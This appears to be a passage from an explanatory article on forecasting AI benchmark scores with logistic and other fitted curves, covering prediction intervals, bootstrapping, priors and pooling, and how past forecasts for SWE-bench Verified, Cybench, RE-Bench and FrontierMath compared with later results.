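Suppose a benchmark has six record scores at half-year intervals, a ceiling of 100% and a residual spread of 0.25 logits. The fitted line predicts a score of 70% a year and a half after the last record. That forecast date is 2.75 years after the average record date (D), and the squared deviations of the record dates from their average sum to 4.375 (S). The square root is then sqrt(1 + 1/6 + D²/S), or 1.70. For a 90% interval from six scores, the t multiplier q is 2.13, so the interval extends 2.13 × 0.25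 × 1.70 = 0.91 logits each way. A score of 70% is 0.85 logits, so the interval runs from -0.06 to 1.75 logits, or from about 49% to 85%.

Inside the square root, the 1 represents noise in the future score, 1/n the uncertainty in the line's height, and D²/S the uncertainty in its slope. The slope term accounts for 60% of the total here. Adding two scores from the year before the first score would reduce that term from 1.73 to 1.01, if progress was equally fast in that year. Using a multiplier of 1.645, which is correct only if the residual spread is known in advance, would narrow the interval to between 54% and 82%.

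The next table assumes that the line rises by 0.8 logits a year.

| Years after the last score | Forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 34% to 68% |
| 1 | 61% | 41% to 78% |
| 1.5 | 70% | 49% to 85% |
| 3 | 89% | 69% to 96% |

The forecast interval keeps widening in logits, but the fixed ceiling compresses it in percentage points, making it narrower after three years than after one.

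A forecast interval for a date is asymmetric. The fitted line reaches a score of 90% after 3.2 years, and the 90% interval for that date runs from 2.1 to 5.3 years. The waiting time is the remaining distance divided by the slope, so underestimating the slope delays the forecast date more than overestimating it by the same amount brings it forward.

### What the interval leaves out

The formula does not account for uncertainty in the ceiling. The six points on the example's line range from 8.7% to 41.3%. Refitting them with a ceiling of 90% lowers the forecast from 70% to 67%. With a ceiling of 57%, which Epoch AI uses for the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, the forecast falls to 52%, and most of the original interval lies above the ceiling.

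It also assumes independent errors. If neighbouring scores have errors with a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, the slope's true standard error is about 1.6 times the reported one. This is partly because correlated errors tend to follow a line, which makes the residual spread look too small. Scores that share a source can have correlated errors. In Costa's record of AI progress, 52 of 71 quantitative results come from a single METR programme, so a flaw in its tasks could affect all 52. Fithian allows for a similar problem within a benchmark by treating an AI's repeated attempts at the same task as correlated.

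The choice of a logistic curve may also be wrong. A Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100% stays within 1.5 percentage points of the example's logistic curve at all six dates, but it predicts 61%, while the logistic curve predicts 70%.

Finally, the pace of progress may change. If the slope in the example doubled just after the last score, the forecast score would be 89%, which is above the interval. If the slope halved, it would be 56%.

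Revising a benchmark can change the apparent rate of progress. Costa compared seven systems on two versions of METR's time horizon test and found that each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Joining the two series without adjustment would make progress look faster than it was.

### Bootstrapping a frontier series

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated fits. The forecaster draws models at random from the data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original. Some models appear several times and others not at all. The forecaster then refits the curve to this sample, records the forecast, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the forecasts.

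Pimpale and colleagues used 10,000 samples to estimate intervals for the dates when AI agents would reach chosen scores. The first two rows use their high-elicitation data. Cybench is a set of cybersecurity tasks.

| Target | Forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
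| 1.0 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

All three intervals extend much further after the forecast than before it. The RE-Bench interval is the widest, at nearly eight years. METR had supplied RE-Bench scores for only eight models. A bootstrap sample of eight scores includes only 5.3 of the original eight on average, and a fit to so few points can have almost any slope. Pimpale and colleagues also note that the median bootstrap date can differ from the forecast based on all the data.

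These intervals don't cover every source of error. Every fit used a fixed ceiling, 100% for the first two benchmarks and 1.67 for RE-Bench, and assumed steady growth in general capability. Pimpale and colleagues warn that reasoning models could make progress faster than forecast.

Resampling also distorts a running maximum, because the resampled frontier is never above the original and is often below it. In the earlier invented example, model G held the final record of 52%, and the previous record was 47%. A random sample of seven, drawn with replacement from those seven models, leaves out G 34% of the time, and the highest score is then at most 47%. No sample can contain a score above 52%, although the real frontier could have been higher with different luck. The slope can move either way, depending on which records are missing.

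Resampling only the record scores avoids this downward shift, but it assumes the same models would always have set the records. A better approach is to simulate a new score for every model from the fitted curve plus noise, take the running maximum, and refit. If models from the same developer share errors, their simulated noise should be correlated.

### Finding the ceilings that the data reject

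The bootstrap is also unreliable when the data barely constrain the ceiling, according to work reviewed in *Making Predictions Using Poorly Identified Mathematical Models* (Simpson and Maclaren, 2024). Intervals of the form "estimate plus or minus some number of standard errors" are flawed in a related way because they always have two finite ends, even when the data can't rule out arbitrarily high values.

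Profile likelihood, used above on five early scores, can give an interval for the ceiling with no upper end. The forecaster refits the curve at many fixed ceilings and rejects those where the log-likelihood is more than 1.92 below its maximum.

The next table applies this to the six points on the example's line, assuming independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Each forecast is for 18 months after the last score.

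| Ceiling | Fall in log-likelihood | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.6 (rejected) | 44% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 48% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 54% |
| 80% | 0.05 | 64% |
| 100% | 0 | 70% |

The data rule out only ceilings below about 48%. The remaining ceilings give central forecasts from about 46% to 70%, before allowing for error in the slope. Because the ceiling can't exceed 100%, uncertainty about it can only lower the 70% forecast.

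Simpson and Maclaren tested the method on a logistic growth model with an added death rate, using 11 simulated measurements. Without deaths, the population would have levelled off at 100, and the interval for this ceiling ran from 74 to 200. But 200 was the highest value they tried, so the data set no upper limit. When they repeated the simulation 5,000 times, the 95% confidence region for all the constants together contained the true values 98% of the time, so it was slightly too large.

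To get a prediction interval, a forecaster can calculate the curve for every combination of constants that the data don't reject and take the range of those curves at each date. Many combinations can give nearly the same curve, so a prediction can be fairly precise even when the estimates of the individual constants are not. This range covers only uncertainty about the curve, so the forecaster still has to add the noise in the future score.

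### Priors and typical slopes

Profile likelihood treats a ceiling of 50% as possible even if an expert audit found hardly any faulty questions. A Bayesian forecaster can include the audit in the prior for the ceiling. If the prior gives equal weight to the four ceilings not ruled out in the table, weighting them by fit gives an average forecast of 63%. If the audit rules out ceilings below 90%, the forecast is between 67% and 70%.

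A prior on the slope can come from other benchmarks. Suppose similar benchmarks rise by an average of 1.2 logits a year, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The six scores in the example give a slope of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.12. Averaging the two slopes, each weighted by the inverse of its squared uncertainty, gives 0.85, so the prior barely changes the estimate. With only three half-yearly scores and the same fitted slope, the standard error would be 0.35 and the weighted average would be 1.03.

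An informal prior can be too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes forecasters who expected SWE-bench Verified to saturate quickly because its scores were on the steep part of the S-curve. The median forecast was 88%, but the final score was 81%.

Pooling fits many benchmarks' score histories together to estimate the typical slope and how much slopes vary around it. Each benchmark keeps its own slope, but the estimate depends more on the other benchmarks when its history is short. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* pools benchmarks while giving each its own guessing floor and noise level, so one noisy test doesn't make the others look equally noisy.

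*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) forecasts how AI agents' scores rise as the agents work longer on a task, using scores after two and four hours to predict those after six to twelve hours. Two scores can't determine an S-curve with three constants, so the paper uses the median slope for that category of task as a prior. In 53 of 252 cases, no curve with exactly that slope passed through both early scores, so the fit was a compromise between the prior and the data.

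Pooling can help a lot when the histories are similar. *Population modeling of tumor growth curves and the reduced Gompertz model* (Vaghi, Rodallec and colleagues, 2020) estimated the ages of breast tumours in mice from three late measurements of each tumour. Using growth curves from the other mice as a prior cut the average error from 78% to 12.2% and the width of the 95% interval from 210 days to 15.6 days. But the paper estimated a past date, so a later change in growth couldn't affect the result. Benchmarks probably also vary more than tumours grown from the same cell line.

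Pooling doesn't correct a mistake that all the fitted curves share. Lee, Lei and Mallick (2020), in *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, fitted S-curves to cases in 40 countries. For forecasts of up to 28 days, the pooled fits had smaller errors than separate ones. But in May 2020, when the United States had 1.42 million cases, the pooled model predicted a final total of 1.76 million. The country later recorded tens of millions. Each country's curve allowed for only one wave, so adding data from the other 39 countries couldn't correct the forecast.

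### The size of the next record

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, pooled 1,552 record improvements on 435 AI benchmarks, with data up to November 2021. They predicted the size of the next record from the number of records so far:

ln(gain) = a + b ln(m) + noise

The gain is the fall in the logit of the error rate, which equals the rise in the logit of the score, and m is the record's place in the sequence. Each benchmark has its own random effect a, drawn from a normal distribution that the model estimates from all the benchmarks. The final fit uses the same b for every benchmark.

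The average a was -1.545 and the average b was -0.573, so a typical benchmark's first improvement is 0.21 logits and its tenth is 0.06. For a score near 50%, those are gains of about 5 and 1.4 percentage points.

The amount of pooling follows from two variances, 0.203 for the differences in a between benchmarks and 1.16 for the noise. With b known, a benchmark's own data have a weight of

0.203 / (0.203 + 1.16/n)

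in the estimate of its a, where n is its number of past improvements. The weight is 34% after three improvements and 68% after twelve, and the rest goes to the average over all benchmarks.

To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla hid the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted it from the rest. The model's mean error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement. On a measure that gives large errors more weight, the model scored 16.9% and the no-improvement forecast 24.0%. A version of the model in which gains shrink exponentially did almost as well, so the data don't show which pattern of decline is right.

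This baseline is easy to beat, because it forecasts no improvement and every hidden result was an improvement. Predicting the average past gain would have been a harder baseline. The benchmark test also doesn't predict when a record will be set, so it can't give a score for a particular date. In the same paper's data on speedrunning, where players try to finish video games as fast as possible, a model of when records occur made forecasts for particular dates possible and lowered the error eight weeks ahead from 3.99% to 3.17%.

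Erdil and Sevilla concluded that benchmarks were far from saturation. If b were below -1, the gains would shrink so fast that their sum would approach a limit, and the benchmark would have a ceiling below 100%. With b at -0.573, the sum grows without limit. Scores kept rising, and Krakauer shows major benchmarks passing 90% at different times up to 2025. Erdil and Sevilla were right that benchmarks had room left in 2021, but the fitted trend did not predict when individual benchmarks would level off.

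They also concluded that sudden large improvements are unlikely but possible. The upper end of the 95% range for the next gain is about 54 times the lower end, and a gain ten times the usual size should occur about once in 50 records.

The record on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, a single gain of 1.29 logits if no other AI model set a record in between. Under the model, a gain at least that large has a probability of about 6% for a benchmark's first improvement and 0.4% for its tenth. One jump, picked because it was large, doesn't refute the model, since an event with a probability of 0.4% should happen somewhere among several hundred records. But it shows why forecasters can't treat rare jumps as impossible. The model also predicts gains per record, not per month, so its predicted gains should be larger if developers release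 fewer AI models with more progress between them.

One AI model can also cause jumps on many benchmarks at once. The noise in the statistical model is independent across benchmarks, so it would underestimate the chance of several large jumps in the same month.

### Averaging several curves

For the six-score example, the logistic predicts 70%, the Gompertz 61% and a straight line through the percentages 59%. Averaging the three forecasts gives 63%.

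One reason to average the forecasts is that the squared error of the average is never larger than the average of the separate squared errors. If the actual score is 65%, the three curves miss by 5, 4 and 6 points, while the average misses by 2. If it is 75%, the average misses by 12 points, compared with 5 for the logistic and 14 and 16 for the other two. Averaging therefore protects against choosing a bad curve, but sometimes does worse than the best one.

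This guarantee can be weak. The six forecasting methods that Pimpale and colleagues backtested had RMSEs from 0.082 to 0.197. If all six were tested on the same scores, an equally weighted average of their forecasts would have had an RMSE of at most 0.126. That limit is well above the best method's error, although the average's actual RMSE could be much lower if the methods erred in different directions.

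Weights based on how well each curve fits are unstable when a benchmark's history is short. Krakauer's published AIC values for MMLU imply weights of 40% for the logistic, 36% for the Gompertz and 23% for the straight line, but correcting AIC for small samples gives the line almost all the weight. Equal weights are safer unless there is a good reason to exclude a curve.

Sometimes there is a good reason to leave a model out. In the tumour data, the logistic fitted badly and the Gompertz fitted well, so including the logistic would probably have made the estimates worse. For a benchmark forecast three years ahead, a straight line that passes 100% by then should be left out, even if it fits the past scores.

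Averaging the ends of the intervals would hide disagreement between the curves. Suppose one curve's 90% interval is 40% to 60% and another's is 60% to 80%. Averaging the ends gives 50% to 70%, which is no wider than either. If the forecaster instead draws the same large number of simulated scores from each curve and takes the middle 90% of the combined set, the interval is about 42% to 78%.

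## How forecasts from fitted curves compared with later scores

Forecast intervals are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. Researchers can test both against later scores, either by running a backtest, in which they hide the later scores from the fit, or by publishing a forecast in advance. In a backtest, they have usually already seen the hidden scores and may choose a curve, ceiling or starting date that happens to suit them. A forecast published in advance can't benefit from hindsight, but few exist for AI benchmarks.

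Pimpale and colleagues backtested a method that predicts Elo ratings from release dates and then scores from Elo, and found a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. Their January 2026 forecasts used the same method and had an RMSE of 12 points on the two benchmarks scored in percentages. Two errors are too few to show that the backtest understated the method's error, and the benchmarks and time span also differed.

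### What a fitted curve should beat

A score that barely moves is easy to forecast, so an error means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is no change, which repeats the latest record. A skill score compares the two errors:

skill = 1 - (error of the forecast / error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that only matches the baseline has 0, and a worse one has a negative skill.

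The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The forecast missed by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5, so its skill (one minus the ratio of the first error to the second) was -3.2.

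The second baseline is a straight line through past scores. A line through the SWE-bench Verified scores of 71.7% in December 2024 and 74.5% in mid-2025 gives 77% for the end of 2025. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% through the same two scores also gives 77%. The actual score was 80.9%, so the logistic curve did no better than the line.

A line through two record scores can also be a very weak baseline. FrontierMath's record rose from 2% to 24% less than two months after the benchmark came out. A line extending that rise would have passed 100% by the summer of 2025, but the actual record at the end of that year was 40.7%.

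Human judgement is the third baseline and is often harder to beat. People can extrapolate the same trend and also consider news, such as the announcement of a new kind of model. If a curve is no more accurate than their median forecast, its main advantage is that others can check the calculation.

### Extrapolations from GPT-3

Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) was an early forecast of this kind. OpenAI had reported results for eight language models of different sizes, the largest being GPT-3. Finnveden grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories and rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as 0 and the best possible result as 1. He fitted straight lines and logistic curves to the scores as a function of the models' loss, and used published scaling laws to estimate how much compute a lower loss would take.

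He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above 90%. He thought the logistic curves were more likely to be too low than too high, because the scores still looked linear and the curves would soon bend.

Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM provided the first test in 2022. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* compared PaLM's scores with logistic curves fitted only to the GPT-3 data.

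| Result for PaLM | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Above the curve | SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests |
| On the curve | Common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension |
| Below the curve | Sentence completion, pronoun resolution, factual questions |
| Average of all categories | On the curve |

The average was more accurate than the individual forecasts because they missed in both directions. The average also depended on weighting every category equally, which Finnveden called arbitrary. PaLM benefited from two more years of research, which should have put it above a curve that accounted only for more compute. Given that, he thought PaLM looked slightly below trend.

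In 2023, Finnveden added PaLM-2 and GPT-4 to the comparison. By then, newer scaling laws had shown how to get the same loss with less compute, so he redrew the horizontal axis and refitted the curves with PaLM included. The new comparisons therefore tested an updated forecast, not the one from 2020.

PaLM-2's training compute was uncertain. Its average score was slightly above the trend if the model had used the equivalent of 3.9 × 10^24 operations, and slightly below if it had used 1.4 × 10^25. The error in predicting this average was therefore less than a factor of 3.6 in compute in either direction.

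OpenAI had reported GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 was above the curve on ARC, a set of school science questions, and below it on WinoGrande, which tests pronoun resolution, and DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic. It was on the curve for HellaSwag, a common-sense test. The average was again on trend, but the four benchmarks were nearly saturated, so there was little room for a large miss.

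These results suggest that the relationship between compute and average scores stayed stable for about three years. They don't show that Finnveden could have predicted when models would reach those scores, because each comparison used an estimate of the new model's actual compute. In 2022 he suggested that harder tests such as MMLU would be more informative, but leading models have since nearly saturated MMLU too.

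### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Two sets of forecasts cover the same benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues published theirs in early 2025 for January 2026. AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the best scores by December 31, 2025, and Epoch AI helped compare the answers with the results. The survey covered five benchmarks, including OSWorld, which consists of simple tasks on a computer.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | After o3 | Fitted curve | Median human forecast | Result |
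|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | – | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

The curve forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are the high-elicitation ones. Pimpale and colleagues made no high-elicitation forecast for RE-Bench, so the forecast of 0.73 doesn't account for better scaffolds.

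On SWE-bench Verified, the curve's forecast was 6 points too high and the median human forecast was 7 points too high. On Cybench, the curve was 16 points too low and the human median was 20 points too low. That 4-point difference is too small to show that the curve was better on Cybench, because the final score was 32 correct answers out of 39, which has a standard error of about 6 points. On RE-Bench, the human median was almost exactly right, while the curve was 0.40 too low.

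All the forecasts in the table beat a forecast of no change, but the margin depends on which starting score is used. On SWE-bench Verified, the human median had a skill of 0.73 measured from the 55% score at the start of the survey, but only 0.23 measured from o3's 71.7%.

The miss on RE-Bench looks larger when measured in time. Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores of 0.73 in January 2026 and 1.0 in December. Their curve, which has a ceiling of 1.67, would reach 1.13 in about mid-2027, almost a year and a half after models reached that score. By the same calculation, models were about six months ahead of the curve on Cybench and about three months behind it on SWE-bench Verified.

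### Why the two sets of forecasts are hard to compare

The human forecasters didn't all have the same information. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was running, and forecasts made afterwards were generally higher, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts*. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 after it. Pimpale and colleagues instead extended a steady trend in Elo.

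The combined FrontierMath forecast of 40% was very close to the actual score, but this is less impressive because neither of the two groups of forecasts was that accurate on its own. The median forecast made before o3 was about 30% too low, and the median made after it was about 10% too high.

Some starting scores were also unreliable. The 24% for o3 on FrontierMath was OpenAI's own measurement, while Epoch AI's highest was about 18.7%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* later acknowledged that the survey's organisers had been unaware of a US AI Safety Institute evaluation on Cybench when the survey ran. The 35% starting score for Cybench may therefore have been too low, which would have made slow progress look more likely.

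Epoch AI suggests two further reasons why the Cybench forecasts were too low, based on a few dozen forecasters' explanations. Some forecasters thought the tasks were hard and didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks. The curve fitted by Pimpale and colleagues didn't include any such expectation about developers, but it was still 16 points too low.

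The benchmark results also had problems. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, after the forecasts were made, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, which can change. RE-Bench's final score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, which would have put both forecasts even further below the result.

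Survey participants could also give 80% intervals, and across the five benchmarks about 81% of the 684 valid intervals contained the result. The share was 87% on SWE-bench Verified but only 70% on Cybench. Overall, this is good calibration, but the evidence is weaker than 684 intervals might suggest because they all forecast the same five results.

### Eight curves and a change of pace

In April 2026, Epoch AI backtested eight types of curve on four measures of capability. It used an expanding-window test, which involved fitting the curves to an early stretch of each measure's data, checking their errors on later data, then adding one observation to the fit and repeating. The main comparison used the RMSE for forecasts up to six months ahead, a period Epoch AI had chosen beforehand.

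The eight candidates were a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line that could change slope once, and five curves that accelerate in different ways. The four measures were Epoch AI's general capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write working machine-learning code.

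Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on every measure except WeirdML. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. A single line through both groups missed that change. Several accelerating curves also did well, so the data don't show exactly how fast progress became.

On WeirdML, a single straight line was best. Epoch AI suggests this could be because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But the test had only about a year of earlier data, so it could have missed a change of pace.

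The success of separate lines depends partly on hindsight. The capability-index backtest started with data up to June 2024 and the time-horizon backtest with data up to January 2024, but the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. A forecaster in June had no reasoning models to fit a second line to, and no obvious reason to plan for one. The result shows what went wrong with a single line, but not that anyone could have chosen separate lines in time.

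It also provides little direct evidence about logistic curves on individual benchmarks. Three of the four measures are composite indices, and none has the fixed ceiling that a percentage score has. None of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling, and five can only accelerate. A change in the pace of general capability gains would still affect a logistic forecast, because it would change the curve's slope against date.

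### Forecasts for 2026

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, fitted logistic curves to frontier models' scores over time on several benchmarks. If these trends continued, models would solve SWE-bench in 2026, RE-Bench in 2027, and FrontierMath as early as 2027.

The SWE-bench forecast was right. The best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 95.0% in June 2026, about the highest possible given the estimated share of impossible problems. However, the forecast didn't specify what score would count as solving the benchmark, and models that had memorized the original fixes had an advantage.

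Pimpale and colleagues were also close in forecasting that SWE-bench Verified scores would reach 90% in March 2026. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April. Their curve was 6 points too high at the end of 2025, but extending it to April gives about 91%, which is 3 points too low. Whether the forecast looks too high or too low depends on when it is checked, because the curve rises smoothly while the record rose 13 points in a single jump.

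One forecast put a score of 1.0 on RE-Bench in December 2026, but models had passed that level by the end of 2025. Its 95% interval probably contained the actual date, but the interval spanned almost eight years, so this is a weak test of its accuracy. *AI in 2030* treated 1.5 as the maximum score on RE-Bench, so the 1.13 reached in 2025 was already 75% of the maximum. The paper's forecast for 2027 can't be checked yet.

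FrontierMath is harder to judge because Epoch AI later found so many errors in it. *AI in 2030* acknowledged that faulty questions could make a perfect score impossible, but expected this to affect the fit little because most scores were well below the ceiling. That assumption is reasonable for forecasting the next few points, but not for forecasting when models will solve the benchmark, because scores on Tiers 1 to 3 of the first version could not exceed 57%.

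The same errors may explain an earlier human forecast. In May 2025, a forecaster who wrote Epoch AI's survey analysis expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% was reasonable. He later blamed his reading of the difficulty tiers and an overreaction to o3's jump. Both may have contributed, but probably no model could have reached 75% by then.

In January 2026, Cotra published year-end forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Three of them extended existing trends:

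| Measure | Level at the time | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours |
| Epoch AI's capability index | 154 | 169 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | about 41% | about 80% |

Cotra's time-horizon forecast implied a doubling about every five months. METR's long-run trend would have given about 16 hours and the faster recent growth of tenfold a year 48 hours, and Cotra chose a figure between them. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. On a logarithmic scale, that increase was more than half the growth forecast for the whole year. Within weeks of making the forecasts, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that those for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

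The capability forecast was almost a straight-line continuation of the index's earlier growth of 15.5 points a year. Scoring it at the end of the year will take some care because the index has changed. It combined 37 benchmarks when Cotra made the forecast, and Epoch AI now fits it to 59, so part of any change in the index could come from the new benchmarks.

Cotra based the FrontierMath forecast on the capability index, which implied about 85%, and lowered it to 80% because progress usually slows near saturation. Both figures are far above the 57% ceiling on the benchmark's first version. A score of 80% is possible on the corrected version, but scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, so reaching 80% would not show that the original extrapolation was correct.

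Human judgement did better on a question with little trend to extrapolate. No model solved the hardest problem at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of solving the hardest one in 2026. *hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems got perfect scores that July.

### Errors at longer horizons and below the midpoint

On SWE-bench Verified, the shorter-range forecast had the larger error, although errors usually grow the further ahead a forecast is made. AI 2027's forecast, made a few months ahead, was 10.5 points too high, while the survey's, made about a year ahead, was 7 points too high. Over periods this short, when a single strong model is released can affect the error more than how far ahead the forecast was made.

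If a logistic curve has a known ceiling but the wrong slope, its forecast error grows steadily in logits. In percentage points, the error grows at first, then shrinks as both the forecast and the actual score approach the ceiling. The table shows how much too high a forecast would be if the ceiling were 100% and scores rose by 1 logit a year instead of the expected 1.3.

| Years ahead | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
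|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 points | 3 points | 2 points |
| 1 | 6 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 15 points | 5 points | 1 point |
| 3 | 16 points | 3 points | 1 point |

A given slope error affects a forecast most when the forecast starts well below the midpoint and extends across the steep part of the curve. The slope is also less certain when scores are that far below the midpoint. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found much greater uncertainty about the difficulty of benchmarks on which most models still score near the bottom of the curve.

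The curve forecasts for the end of 2025 fit this pattern. The miss was smallest, at 6 points, on SWE-bench Verified, the only one of the three benchmarks already above its midpoint. It was 16 points on Cybench and 24% of the assumed ceiling on RE-Bench. The human forecasts followed the pattern less consistently. Their largest miss was on Cybench, which started below its midpoint, but the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, which also started below theirs.

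The errors were more consistent in direction. Both the curve and the human medians were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on every benchmark that started below its midpoint, although two of the human errors were very small. The low forecasts could have come from overestimating the difficulty of new benchmarks or from the faster progress that came with reasoning models. Five benchmarks in a single year are too few to distinguish between these explanations.
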